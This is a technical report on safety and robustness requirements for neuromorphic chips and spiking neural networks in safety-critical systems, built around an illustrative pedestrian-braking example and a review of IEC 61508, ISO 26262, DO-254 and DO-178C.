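# Safety and robustness requirements for neuromorphic systems in safety-critical applications

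## Neuromorphic hardware and the demands of safety assurance

Neuromorphic computing models computer design on the brain's networks of neurons. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, coined the word "neuromorphic" and in the 1980s developed analogue circuits that imitate neurons and synapses, the connections between them. The field now includes chips, sensors and software. Most neuromorphic systems run spiking neural networks, whose units keep an internal state over time and send one another discrete pulses called spikes.

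Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic systems in Manchester, explains the hardware in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing* (Scallan, 2026). Processors stay idle until a spike arrives, and data is stored close to the circuit that uses it, so moving it takes little energy. These energy savings attract designers of battery-powered devices, vehicles and spacecraft.

Some of those uses are safety-critical. Goodloe's *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems* defines a safety-critical system as one whose failure could cause loss of life, significant property damage or damage to the environment. The usual examples are aircraft, cars and medical devices. Before such a system enters service, its maker has to show that it is safe enough. The established methods for showing this were developed for software written to explicit requirements and digital circuits whose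 copies all behave alike. A spiking network instead learns its behaviour from training examples, and no two copies of some neuromorphic chips behave exactly alike.

### How a spiking neuron computes

The commonest unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds one number, the membrane potential *u*, and updates it at every step:

u(t) = β · u(t−1) + Σ wᵢ · xᵢ(t)

The factor β, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old potential that remains after the leak. The input xᵢ is 1 if input *i* spikes at that step and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the weight of that connection, positive or negative. If *u* reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes and its potential resets, usually to 0.

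In this example, β = 0.8 and θ = 1.0. Input A has weight 0.5 and spikes at steps 1 and 3, and input B has weight 0.4 and spikes at step 4.

| Step | Input | Left after leak | Added | Potential | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.500 | none |
| 2 | none | 0.400 | 0 | 0.400 | none |
| 3 | A | 0.320 | 0.5 | 0.820 | none |
| 4 | B | 0.656 | 0.4 | 1.056 | spike, reset to 0 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

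If B's spike arrives one step late, the potential is 0.656 at step 4 and 0.525 + 0.4 = 0.925 at step 5, which is below the threshold. The neuron never fires, although every input spike arrived and every weight was correct. A timing error in a spiking network can therefore change the network's answer.

How much a lost spike matters depends on how the network represents values. In a rate code, the value is the number of spikes in a window divided by the number of time steps (the update rounds a network runs before its output is read). If a neuron spikes 40 times in 100 time steps, it represents 0.40, and losing one spike changes that to 0.39. In a time-to-first-spike code, an earlier spike means a larger value. A single spike carries the whole value, so losing it removes the value altogether. *Spike-based neuromorphic computing*, a tutorial on the whole field by Gebregiorgis, Yousefzadeh and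 colleagues, states that sparser codes carry more information per spike but are more sensitive to spike loss. Most current systems use rate codes, largely because conventional networks map onto them easily.

That mapping is one of two main ways to obtain a trained network. Ordinary training adjusts each weight along the gradient of the error, but a hard threshold has no useful gradient because its gradient is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Engineers can avoid this problem by training a conventional network and then replacing each unit with a spiking neuron whose firing rate approximates the unit's output. The resulting network usually does not use spike timing, so Gebregiorgis and colleagues consider it less computationally efficient.

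The alternative is to train the spiking network directly. The most flexible method keeps the hard threshold when the network runs, but replaces the threshold's derivative with a smooth function when computing weight changes in training. With this "surrogate gradient", the network can use spike rates, spike timing or both, and can approach or exceed the accuracy of conventional networks. However, a directly trained network is harder to assess because it lacks the conventional counterpart that engineers can use to check a converted network's outputs.

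The input often comes from an event camera, which reports changes in brightness at each pixel as they occur instead of sending full frames. Gebregiorgis and colleagues think event-based vision is probably the most developed neuromorphic application, with uses in robotics, autonomous vehicles and augmented reality. They note that it works well in low light.

### Digital, mixed-signal and memristor-based chips

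Digital neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and Manchester's SpiNNaker, calculate the neuron equation in discrete steps with ordinary logic. Most save area by time-multiplexing, in which one circuit updates hundreds of neurons in turn and keeps their states in a shared memory. If the whole chip runs on one clock, a software model can match it exactly, so a test on the model is also evidence about the chip. Loihi and some other designs run without a global clock, so the order and timing of events need separate attention.

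Mixed-signal chips compute with analogue quantities, typically a voltage or current that represents the membrane potential, and send spikes between neurons digitally. Examples include ROLLS, DYNAPs, Neurogrid and the BrainScaleS machines. These chips can use very little energy, but nominally identical circuits differ slightly from one another, and their behaviour shifts with noise, supply voltage and temperature. The same weights loaded into two mixed-signal chips therefore produce two slightly different networks. Training with the chip in the loop can correct for much of this, but the correction then applies only to that chip. Gebregiorgis and colleagues leave open whether the variation is a defect, as in conventional circuit design, or something useful, as it may be in the brain.

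Memristor-based chips store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell that keeps its value without power. The cells sit at the crossings of a grid's rows and columns. A voltage on a row drives a current through each cell in proportion to its conductance, and the currents add up along each column, so the grid itself computes the weighted sum Σ wᵢ · xᵢ. However, phase-change and resistive cells degrade with use. Magnetic cells hardly wear, but their "on" and "off" resistances are close together, so they need sensitive readout.

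Chips of the same type can differ in whether and how they learn. Neurogrid, DYNAPs, TrueNorth and µBrain use fixed weights, which engineers train elsewhere and load onto the chip. ROLLS, ODIN and BrainScaleS-1 change their own weights by rules that depend on the activity of the neurons at either end of a connection. Loihi, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS-2 let the user program the learning rule, while SPOON and ReckOn use simplified versions of the error-driven training common in conventional networks.

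A device with fixed weights gives the assessor a stable object to examine, but Gebregiorgis and colleagues point out that it meets its specification only while its inputs resemble its training data. A device that keeps learning may adapt when conditions change, but it may also drift away from the network that the assessor examined.

### What is in use in late 2026

Neuromorphic chips are on sale and already used in products, mostly small ones. BrainChip's AKD1500, a digital chip that draws less than 300 milliwatts, has begun shipping in production quantities to customers in defence and wearables, according to Design & Reuse's *BrainChip Announces Commercial Availability and Production Shipments of AKD1500 Neuromorphic Processors* of July 2026. BrainChip advertises on-device learning. The announcement does not describe what the chip does in either market, and qualification for industrial and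 military environments was still under way when shipments began. It lists cars and aerospace as intended applications but names no customers for them.

The Dutch company Innatera sells a microcontroller called Pulsar. Flaherty's *Innatera claims world's first mass-market neuromorphic microcontroller for the sensor edge* reports that it combines analogue and digital spiking circuits with a conventional network accelerator and an ordinary processor core, and costs under $5 in volume. The manufacturer Joya Design has built Pulsar into a ready-to-deploy consumer audio module, described in Semicon Leaders Asia's *Innatera and Joya Design Bring Neuromorphic Semiconductor Technology to Consumer Audio* (2026). Audio of this kind is a convenience function, and if the chip misrecognises a command, the user can repeat it.

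At the other end of the scale, the Dresden company Sparxity sells data-centre racks of SpiNNaker2 chips. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) reports the company's count of 70,000 chips built, 12 racks deployed and 30 customers. These machines run AI workloads and do not control safety-critical functions such as braking.

The uses closer to safety are less mature. In September 2026 BrainChip (2026) demonstrated radar classification, human presence detection and fall detection live at a trade fair. Fall detection could become a safety function, since a missed fall may leave an injured person without help, but the demonstration provides little evidence of how often the system would miss one. Tapson (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing in Space*, argues on BrainChip's behalf for neuromorphic processors aboard spacecraft, where power is scarce and no repair crew can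 come. These conditions make the chip attractive but also call for strong evidence about faults.

### The vocabulary of assurance

Safety work starts from hazards, which are conditions of the system that can lead to harm. Examples are an emergency brake that stays off when a pedestrian steps out, or one that engages when the motorway ahead is clear and a lorry is close behind. Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on electronic systems working correctly or failing safely.

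Engineers treat random hardware failures and design errors differently. A random hardware failure occurs in one device at an unpredictable time, for instance when a transistor wears out or a particle flips a stored bit (a single-event upset). Such failures have a rate, and a second copy of the hardware helps because both copies are unlikely to fail at once. A design error is present in every copy from the start and causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions recur, so two identical copies will fail together.

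A trained network that overlooks pedestrians in wheelchairs has a design error, even though no engineer wrote the faulty rule. Other neuromorphic behaviour is harder to classify. The mismatch in a mixed-signal chip is fixed from manufacture, like a design error, but differs from one chip to the next. Because a device that learns is changed by its own history, it can acquire an error that no other copy has.

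Verification checks whether the system meets its specification. In Goodloe's formulation, if a stated initial condition ψ holds and the system runs, it must end in a state where the requirement φ is true. Validation checks whether the system and the specification itself suit the real use. For conventional software, engineers can trace each requirement down to code and tests. For perception, there may be no precise requirement to trace. Goodloe gives the example of a bird photograph classifier, which may come with gigabytes of examples, though nobody can write down exactly what constitutes a hummingbird. The same is true of a pedestrian, whatever kind of network is used.

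The integrity level determines how strict the evidence must be. General industry uses safety integrity levels (SIL) from IEC 61508, and carmakers use automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from ISO 26262. Civil aviation uses development assurance levels (DAL), which depend on how severe a failure would be. The accompanying numerical targets are often given in failures in time (FIT), where one FIT is one failure per billion hours of operation.

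| Scheme | Level | Upper limit per hour | In FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, continuous operation | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL A | no target | – |
| | ASIL B | 10⁻⁷ (recommended) | 100 |
| | ASIL C | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ | 10 |
| Large civil aircraft | DAL D, minor effect | 10⁻³ (for reference) | 1,000,000 |
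| | DAL C, major | 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 |
| | DAL B, hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| | DAL A, catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 |

For protective functions that act only rarely, IEC 61508 instead limits the probability of failure each time the function is needed, from one in ten at SIL 1 to one in ten thousand at SIL 4.

A million cars that each drive 400 hours a year accumulate 400 million hours. At 10 FIT, that fleet would have about four dangerous failures of the function a year. The allowance covers everything from sensor to brake, so a neuromorphic chip gets only a share of it. A maker cannot demonstrate such a rate just by running the device, because 95 per cent confidence in 10⁻⁸ per hour takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one unit. Engineers instead calculate the rate from component failure rates and from diagnostic coverage, the share of the dangerous failure rate that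 built-in checks detect.

The SIL and ASIL figures in the table apply to random hardware failures. For design errors, a higher level requires stricter development and testing, but no failure rate is calculated. In aviation, the probability applies to the failure condition of the aircraft system, and the DAL sets how rigorous development must be. A network's accuracy therefore cannot be compared with the figures in the table. A network that misreads one frame in a hundred, at ten frames a second, makes 360 mistakes an hour. Most of them may be harmless and some will come in long runs, but calculations of chip reliability will not account for any of them.

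The maker combines all this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For example, the claim that a braking function is acceptably safe on motorways might rest on narrower claims about the hazards found, the hardware failure rate and the network's behaviour, each supported by its own analyses or test results. An assessor looks for weak evidence and for steps in the argument that do not follow.

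### The claim of natural fault tolerance

Advocates of neuromorphic hardware regularly claim that brain-like systems tolerate faults by nature. Gebregiorgis and colleagues list fault tolerance among the essential properties of any neural system and write of the "inherent fault tolerance" of spiking networks, which chip designers exploit to save energy by computing less precisely. A plausible mechanism is that a network spreads its information over many connections, so the loss of one may matter little. The leak also helps because it shrinks disturbances to the membrane potential. With β = 0.8, only about a tenth of a disturbance remains after ten steps, provided it has not already caused or suppressed a spike.

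But the same tutorial contains a counterexample. In a small network with three inputs and one output, a single delayed spike is enough to suppress the output spike, much as in the worked example above. When the tutorial applies that network to image smoothing, variation in spike delay visibly degrades the image. Chips are also built differently from brains. If one circuit on a time-multiplexed chip updates hundreds of neurons, a permanent fault in it can disturb all of them. A corrupted weight also stays wrong until something rewrites it.

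So the claim is best treated as a hypothesis, and its general form is too vague to test. A testable version specifies the fault, its location and the harm allowed. For example, it might state that flipping any one bit in the stored weights raises the rate of missed pedestrians by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Engineers can check such a claim by fault injection, which means deliberately introducing the faults in simulation or hardware and observing their effects. The results may well differ between two networks on the same chip.

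## Finding the hazards and writing the safety requirements

A claim such as "one flipped bit raises the rate of missed pedestrians by at most 0.1 percentage points" needs a reason for choosing 0.1. To set such limits, safety engineers list the ways the whole vehicle or device could hurt someone, decide how rare each must be and how fast the system must respond, and then divide those limits among the parts.

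The example here is an invented car with automatic emergency braking, and all its figures are illustrative. An event camera behind the windscreen feeds a spiking detector on a neuromorphic chip. Every 20 milliseconds the detector gives a reading, positive if it finds a pedestrian in the car's path. The brake controller brakes fully once three of the last eight readings are positive. The car also has a fallback, a conventional camera and neural network on a separate processor. The fallback runs all the time, but the brake controller uses its output only when built-in checks find a fault in the event camera or the neuromorphic chip.

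### Hazards and integrity levels

The car can fail to brake, brake for no reason, or brake too late to stop. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues analysed similar hazards in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022). They built SMIRK, a system that brakes for pedestrians, in a simulator with radar, an ordinary camera and a conventional network. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but controllable, since the driver can still brake. They rated braking for no reason, or "ghost braking", as slightly less severe but almost uncontrollable, because the driver has no chance to counter it.

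Controllability matters because it is one of the three factors that determine the integrity level in ISO 26262. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) lists these as the severity of the outcome, the probability of exposure and the driver's ability to control the situation. The standard grades severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. A controllability grade of 3 means that fewer than 90 per cent of drivers or other road users could usually avoid the harm. The sum of the three grades gives the level, with 7 for ASIL A, 8 for B, 9 for C and 10 for D.

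| Hazard in the example | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed braking | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
| Late braking | 3 | 3 | 2 | ASIL B |
| False braking | 3 | 3 | 3 | ASIL C |

False braking gets the strictest level because it creates a danger on a clear road. If the system fails to brake for a pedestrian, the driver is in roughly the same position as the driver of an older car without automatic braking. In a driverless car, nobody could brake instead, so missed braking would also rise to ASIL C.

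*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the level is assigned to a safety goal, such as "the car does not brake without cause", and that every requirement derived from that goal inherits the level. The spiking detector can trigger the brake, so it inherits ASIL C.

### Dividing the failure rate and the time

ASIL B and C both correspond to 100 FIT for random hardware failures. For each hazard, the maker splits both that figure and the available time among the parts.

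| Part | Failure budget per hazard | Time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Event camera and data link | 20 FIT | 40 ms |
| Neuromorphic chip running the detector | 30 FIT | 160 ms |
| Fallback and switch-over | 10 FIT | runs in parallel |
| Brake controller and actuator | 25 FIT | 300 ms |
| Reserve | 15 FIT | – |
| Total | 100 FIT | 500 ms |

Suppose the chip's dangerous failures occur at 300 FIT before any checks. To meet the budget of 30 FIT, the safety requirement must specify 90 per cent diagnostic coverage, which means that the checks must catch 90 per cent of these failures so that the fallback can take over.

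The 500 milliseconds come from the car's stopping distance. At 50 km/h it covers 13.9 metres a second, and braking at 8 m/s² stops it in 13.9² / (2 × 8) = 12.1 metres. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and full braking starts half a second later, the car travels 6.9 metres before braking and stops one metre short of the pedestrian.

One metre leaves little room for variation in when a car brakes. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, responds to a carmakers' association that had cited NHTSA's own tests of three vehicles. In those tests, the moment of braking, measured as time left before collision, varied by at least 0.15 seconds. At 40 km/h a car covers 1.7 metres in that time. The time budgets therefore have to be worst-case limits, and proving that a chip keeps to its limit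 takes a separate timing analysis.

The camera's 40 milliseconds look achievable in ordinary conditions. In *Real-world Latency Analysis of Vehicular Visible Light Communication with Multiple LED Transmitters*, Soga, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) drove an event camera past blinking roadside lights that carried data, and processing took only 10 to 16 milliseconds. But the delay grew as the car came closer, because the lights filled more of the image and triggered more events, whereas emergency braking requires the delay to shrink as the car nears an obstacle.

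### Why average accuracy is not a safety requirement

Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's path in 10 per cent of its readings. It has time for eight readings and needs three positive ones, so the car brakes late if six or more are misses. If the misses were independent, that would happen in about one approach in 43,000. Now suppose the detector always detects nine pedestrians out of ten and never detects the tenth, perhaps because of a dark coat. It still misses in 10 per cent of readings, but the car fails to brake in time in one approach in ten.

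In practice, misses tend to cluster because consecutive readings cover almost the same scene. In a spiking network, membrane potentials also carry over from one reading to the next, which can make the errors more correlated.

An average also depends on the mix of test data. Gehrig, Aarents and colleagues (2021), in *DSEC*, recorded 53 minutes of Swiss driving with pairs of event cameras and tested a network that estimates distance from the shift between the two views. The network's estimate of the shift was wrong by more than one pixel in 10.5 per cent of cases in Zurich by day and 15.5 per cent by night. The overall figure was 10.9 per cent, which doesn't show that the network did worse at night.

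Percentages are even less informative for false braking. At 50 readings a second, a detector that is right 99.99 per cent of the time is still wrong 18 times an hour.

Borg and colleagues set average targets for SMIRK, including 93 per cent accuracy within 80 metres. They also limited runs of misses, which relate more closely to the hazard. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than one image. The requirement does not limit the misses in the remaining 1 per cent.

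### Failures particular to event-driven systems

Gehrig and colleagues note that a stationary event camera facing a static scene under constant light triggers no events. The system also receives no events if the camera is dead or its cable is broken.

The problem remains when the car is moving. The edges of a person half a metre wide, standing directly ahead at 20 metres, move outwards by only about five pixels a second on a 640-pixel sensor with a 60-degree view, which is less than one pixel in the detector's 160 milliseconds. Moving limbs and vibration add events, but a pedestrian the car is about to hit may still produce fewer events than most other things in view.

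Too many events at once can also delay or lose data. At night, Gehrig and colleagues passed a flashing street lamp that repeatedly triggered events across many pixels. On rare occasions, the camera's readout could saturate and slightly delay the events. Soga and colleagues warn that a car-mounted camera can also exceed the capacity of its data link and lose events. They avoided this by suppressing events for falling brightness, but doing so would remove part of a pedestrian detector's input.

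If a camera emits 60 million events a second for a tenth of a second and the link carries 30 million a second, three million events are still queued when the burst ends. The last of them arrives 100 milliseconds late, which is two and a half times the camera's whole latency budget.

Rain adds to the load because drops trigger events on top of those from the background, as *EGVD* (2023) describes. The number of added events depends on the camera and the windscreen, so the maker has to measure it. Bright lamps can also hide part of the view. In the driving recordings of *ViViD++* (2022), street lamps caused artefacts and the camera lost visual information near them. A higher-resolution sensor may make matters worse, since Gehrig and Scaramuzza (2022) found in *Are High-Resolution Event Cameras Really Needed?* that high-resolution cameras produce more events per pixel, and therefore more noise,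 in low light and at high speed.

In some designs, the event rate determines how often the network runs. *DDD17* (2017), a set of driving recordings, gives a range of about 1 to 1,000 input frames a second for such a network. At the slowest rate, the wait for one frame is about a second, which is twice the example's deadline. The example avoids this delay by reading the detector at fixed intervals.

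Darkness causes another kind of delay. *Seeing Motion at Nighttime with an Event Camera* (2024) attributes the events that trail behind moving objects to the pixels' slower response in low light. The car may therefore brake late even if the detector recognises the pedestrian correctly.

Inside the network, a neuron can fire at most once per time step. Under a rate code, a neuron that fires at every step represents 1.00, and any stronger input produces the same output. A flickering lamp can push neurons to this limit, and a pedestrian in front of the lamp then does not change what the next layer receives.

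Earlier input can affect later readings as well. With a leak factor β of 0.8, a neuron's old potential soon fades. With β = 0.99 and steps of one millisecond, 82 per cent of it remains after 20 milliseconds, and it takes 460 milliseconds to fall to 1 per cent. The glare of a passing headlamp could therefore affect readings for nearly half a second. Resetting every neuron between readings would prevent that, but it would also erase the sparse events from a pedestrian straight ahead that a slow leak lets the network accumulate. The designer has to decide whether to reset the neurons, and test that decision in both situations.

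Weights can drift if the chip stores them in memory cells that age or if it keeps learning. Drift is not obvious because the chip still produces plausible readings at the usual rate.

### Wording that a test can settle

The US braking standard is a good model of testable wording. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* sets speeds, lighting and distances, and requires that the car not touch the vehicle or mannequin ahead, without prescribing a sensor or a network. In its tests for false braking, which include driving over a steel plate, the extra deceleration must stay below 0.25 g.

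Carmakers asked for a pass mark of five runs out of seven, and NHTSA refused. The refusal makes sense because a car that has a one-in-five chance of hitting the mannequin on each run would pass a five-out-of-seven rule 85 per cent of the time, but would complete all seven runs without contact only 21 per cent of the time.

A requirement also needs an agreed test. The standard requires the car to continuously detect malfunctions, including a blocked sensor, and warn the driver. In 2024 the regulator rejected a request for a procedure to test this. It proposed one in November 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. The proposal would also move the main deadline to September 2031, because current systems still struggle to avoid contact at high speed and in low light.

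A car that passes the official tests may still be untested against the failures above, because the tests exclude rain, fog and a low sun ahead. They also allow no other stationary object within 7.4 metres of the car's path, which rules out a lamp at the kerb. The maker of the example car therefore needs its own requirements. The upper event rate in R4 is the specified maximum of the camera that Roffe, Akolkar and colleagues exposed to a neutron beam in *Neutron-Induced, Single-Event Effects on Neuromorphic Event-based Vision Sensor* (2021).

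| | Failure | Requirement (illustrative) | Acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Missed or late detection | The detector misses at most five of the first eight readings in any approach. | 3,000 staged approaches each by day, at night, under street lamps and in rain, with no violation |
| R2 | False braking | The car brakes without cause less than once in 100,000 hours. | 300,000 hours of driving with the brakes disconnected and no false command |
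| R3 | Silence | If the camera, link or chip stops passing events, the fallback takes over and a warning lamp lights within 100 ms. | 3,000 cuts of power or data at random moments, half of them with the car parked facing a blank wall; all caught in time |
| R4 | Flood or slow pixels | Events reach the chip within 40 ms of the brightness change, at up to 66 million events a second and down to 0.2 lux, or the fallback takes over within 100 ms. | Timed light pulses in the dark; replayed rain and lamp flicker at 100 and 120 Hz, with the event rate raised in steps to the maximum |
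| R5 | Saturated neurons | If over 5 per cent of any layer fires at every step, the reading is invalid; after three invalid readings in a row, the fallback takes over. | 3,000 approaches to a mannequin in front of flickering lamps; R1 holds or the fallback takes over |
| R6 | Leftover state | Earlier input changes at most one of the first eight readings. | 3,000 pedestrian clips, each replayed after a tunnel, a flood and an empty road, compared with a freshly reset chip |
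| R7 | Drifting weights | At each start the chip runs 50 stored clips; if more than two results differ from the record, the fallback takes over. | 300 altered sets of weights, each raising missed pedestrians by one percentage point; the check rejects all |

The trial numbers come from the rule of thumb that if *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate is below 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. So 3,000 approaches without a failure support a rate below one in 1,000 for the conditions tested, but provide little evidence about other conditions.

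To meet R3, the system needs a way to tell a quiet road from a dead camera. The maker could put a small light in the camera housing that blinks 50 times a second in one corner of the image. If five blinks in a row produce no events, something has failed. This checks the path from that corner to the chip, but it would miss dead pixels elsewhere or mud on the windscreen, so the maker would also have to compare the event camera's view with the ordinary camera's. For R7, the maker should choose clips that the released network only just gets right, because it would still get easy clips right after considerable drift.

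Goodloe calls a requirement "actionable" when it states precisely what the system must do, and so what counts as a failure. R3 to R7 largely meet that standard because an engineer can check a delay or a switch-over without defining a pedestrian. R1 and R2 depend on examples of pedestrians and clear roads, so the evidence for them can only be statistical.

R2 requires a lot of evidence. *A Large Scale Event-based Detection Dataset for Automotive* (2020) contains 39.32 hours of driving, collected over a year. If a detector processed all of it without a false braking command, the result would show only that such commands come less than once in 13 hours. To reach 300,000 hours, a maker with 1,000 test cars would need 300 hours from each. The maker could replay the recordings through a retrained network if nobody had used them for training, but a new camera with different pixels would need new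 recordings.

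## Applying the standards for embedded hardware and software

Many requirements in the braking example concern electronics more than perception. For instance, whether the fallback takes over within 100 milliseconds depends on a timer, some wiring and a few lines of code. Engineers have long had standards for these. The main ones are IEC 61508, ISO 26262, DO-254 for aircraft electronics and DO-178C for aircraft software. Their current editions date from 2000 to 2018, and committees are revising all except DO-178C.

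### What each standard requires

IEC 61508, from which ISO 26262 is derived, sets failure limits and development rules for each SIL. It also restricts the SIL that developers can claim for a single channel without a backup, based on the safe failure fraction, which is the share of failures that are either harmless or detected by a check. A complex device such as a processor needs at least 90 per cent for SIL 2 and 99 per cent for SIL 3.

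Conventional processors can reach such figures by running two cores in lockstep, with both executing the same instructions and a comparator checking the results. *Safety Assessment and Design of Dependable Cybercars* (Munir, 2017) gives the example of a Texas Instruments chip that an outside assessor certified as capable of SIL 3. A clocked digital neuromorphic chip could use the same arrangement because the outputs of two healthy copies match exactly. The outputs of two mixed-signal circuits never match exactly, even without a fault, so their comparator needs a tolerance and will miss any fault whose effect stays within it.

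The second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010, is still in force. According to IEC, voting on the third edition's hardware part closed on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The new edition moves the semiconductor material into a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1, so a team starting a chip design now should plan for it.

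ISO 26262 is in its second edition, from 2018. Part 5 covers hardware and requires the maker to calculate how well the design copes with random faults. Part 11 explains how to apply the standard to semiconductors. Its contents list has chapters on digital circuits and memories, analogue and mixed-signal circuits, programmable logic, multi-core chips and sensors, but no heading for neural or memristive circuits (ISO, 2018).

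A digital neuromorphic chip fits the existing chapters fairly well because it consists of ordinary logic and memory. The designer of a memristor-based chip has to propose a fault analysis. The standard permits this because ISO describes Part 11 as informative and open to other interpretations, but the assessor then has no agreed text to judge the proposal against. The next edition won't settle this soon. Drafts of Part 5 and of Part 8, whose scope includes software tools, went out for a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, while Part 11 was still a working draft this year.

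ISO 26262 also excludes "nominal performance", meaning how well a system functions when nothing is broken. If every circuit works but the detector misses a pedestrian in a dark coat, the failure falls outside the standard. Newer standards, some specific to AI, cover such failures.

EASA's *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) dates DO-254 to April 2000. Under DO-254, the developer writes requirements for the hardware, designs it and verifies it against them, with more rigour at higher DALs. A company that designs its own digital neuromorphic chip can follow this process as it would for any other logic.

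Most aircraft suppliers would buy the chip instead, and would never see its circuit diagrams. *AC 20-152A* (2022), a circular from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, adds objectives for such cases. *Order 8110.105B and the Evolution of Guidance Surrounding DO-254* (2024) counts seven for purchased circuit designs and eight for off-the-shelf devices. Meeting these objectives depends heavily on information from the manufacturer, and a young neuromorphic product has little service history. The circular also does not cover single-event effects, so the applicant must agree the radiation evidence with the regulator separately. RTCA, the US body that publishes both aircraft standards, began updating DO-254 in February 2025 (RTCA, 2026). The FAA (2026) still listed the new version as work in progress in June.

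DO-178C dates from December 2011, and EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* accepts it in Europe. The FAA's list contains no successor, but it does include a supplement on off-the-shelf and open-source software, which could help because many tools for spiking networks are open source. The conventional software around a spiking network, such as the camera driver and the brake controller's counting rule in the braking example, can meet DO-178C in full, but it is difficult to apply the standard to the trained network.

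### Assumptions under strain

All four standards call for engineers to trace each requirement to the part of the design that meets it. Engineers can trace the 100-millisecond switch-over to a timer, a comparison in code and a test. But they can trace the requirement that the detector miss at most five of the first eight readings only as far as the network, because no particular weight implements it.

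If the weights on a digital chip are fixed, the maker can at least trace them as a whole by recording the training data, settings and software version that produced the weight file, and using a checksum to confirm that the chip holds that file. DO-178C classes such data as parameter data items, which developers verify separately from the code. However, it relies on requirements to define the correct values, and nobody can specify what an individual weight should be. RTCA's members have recommended several papers on machine learning, one of which will probably cover links between high-level and low-level requirements.

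Each mixed-signal chip needs its own record, because calibration adjusts each one differently. If a chip learns in service, traceability ends at the first weight change unless the chip logs its weight changes.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Goodloe notes that DO-178C requires the strictest form, modified condition/decision coverage, for the most critical software. Tests must show, among other things, that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose a neuron fires if its potential has reached the threshold and it is not resting after an earlier spike. Covering this decision takes three tests, one in which both conditions hold and two in which a different one fails. If the same code updates a million neurons, these three tests fully cover the firing decision for all of them but provide no evidence about the weights.

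Goodloe considers counting the neurons that fire during testing a form of coverage that is easy to achieve and not very meaningful. So on a digital chip, test coverage of the neuron circuit and its software is still useful evidence about those parts, but it provides little evidence about the trained behaviour. An analogue neuron has no branches to count. On a learning chip, tests can cover every branch of the learning rule without exercising the weights that the rule will later produce.

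Hardware analysis starts from a **fault model**, a list of the ways each circuit block can fail. *HCCA-SAFE* explains that ISO 26262 divides random hardware faults into two main groups: permanent faults, such as a signal stuck at 0 or 1, and transient faults, such as a bit flipped by radiation. Both groups apply directly to a digital neuromorphic chip, but the engineer has to work out how each fault affects the network. A stuck address bit, for example, may send spikes to the wrong neurons.

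Faults are harder to define in a mixed-signal chip. If thresholds normally vary by 5 per cent from one neuron to the next, a neuron that is off by 8 per cent could be broken or just unusual. Learning also blurs the distinction between transient and permanent faults. A flipped bit that causes one false spike is transient, but if the learning rule changes a weight in response to that spike, the weight stays wrong after the bit returns to its correct value.

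Testing also assumes **repeatable execution**, which lets an engineer rerun a failed test and find the cause. Goodloe notes that guidelines for critical software restrict non-determinism for this reason. A clocked digital chip gives the same output every time if the test restores the neurons' state and replays the events with their original timing. A chip without a global clock may process simultaneous spikes in a different order on each run, so its designer has to either show that the order doesn't affect the output or enforce a fixed order.

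Because of noise, a mixed-signal chip can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. A tester needs 300 runs without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chip gets a stored clip right at least 99 per cent of the time. A set of 50 clips therefore needs 15,000 runs, compared with 50 on a clocked chip, and the results apply only to the chip tested. Running the test can change a learning chip, so the tester has to restore the saved weights before each run.

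If several functions share a chip, the maker must also set a limit on **interference between cores**. Suppose the car's neuromorphic chip runs both the pedestrian detector and a network that recognises hand gestures in the cabin, and both send spikes over a link that carries 100 million a second. The pedestrian detector sends 20 million a second. If the gesture network sends 140 million a second for 10 milliseconds, 600,000 spikes pile up and the last arrives 6 milliseconds late. That is a delay of six one-millisecond time steps, and a delay of one step was enough to silence the neuron in the earlier worked example.

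Munir explains that a component serving several functions takes the highest integrity level among them, so the gesture network's traffic falls under ASIL C. On a digital chip, the designer can cap each network's spike rate in hardware or give the detector its own link. Mixed-signal cores can also disturb each other through the shared power supply, which shifts the behaviour of neighbouring neurons. Capping the spike rate only partly controls this. If the detector learns from spike timing, late spikes may also change its weights.

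The last assumption concerns **tools**. IEC (2010) and ISO 26262 both have requirements for development tools, and the European rules for DO-178C recognise a separate document on qualifying them. How much evidence a tool needs depends on whether it could introduce or hide an error, and on whether a later step would catch that error. A neuromorphic toolchain can introduce errors when it trains the network, rounds the weights to a few bits, assigns neurons to cores and sets up the routes between them.

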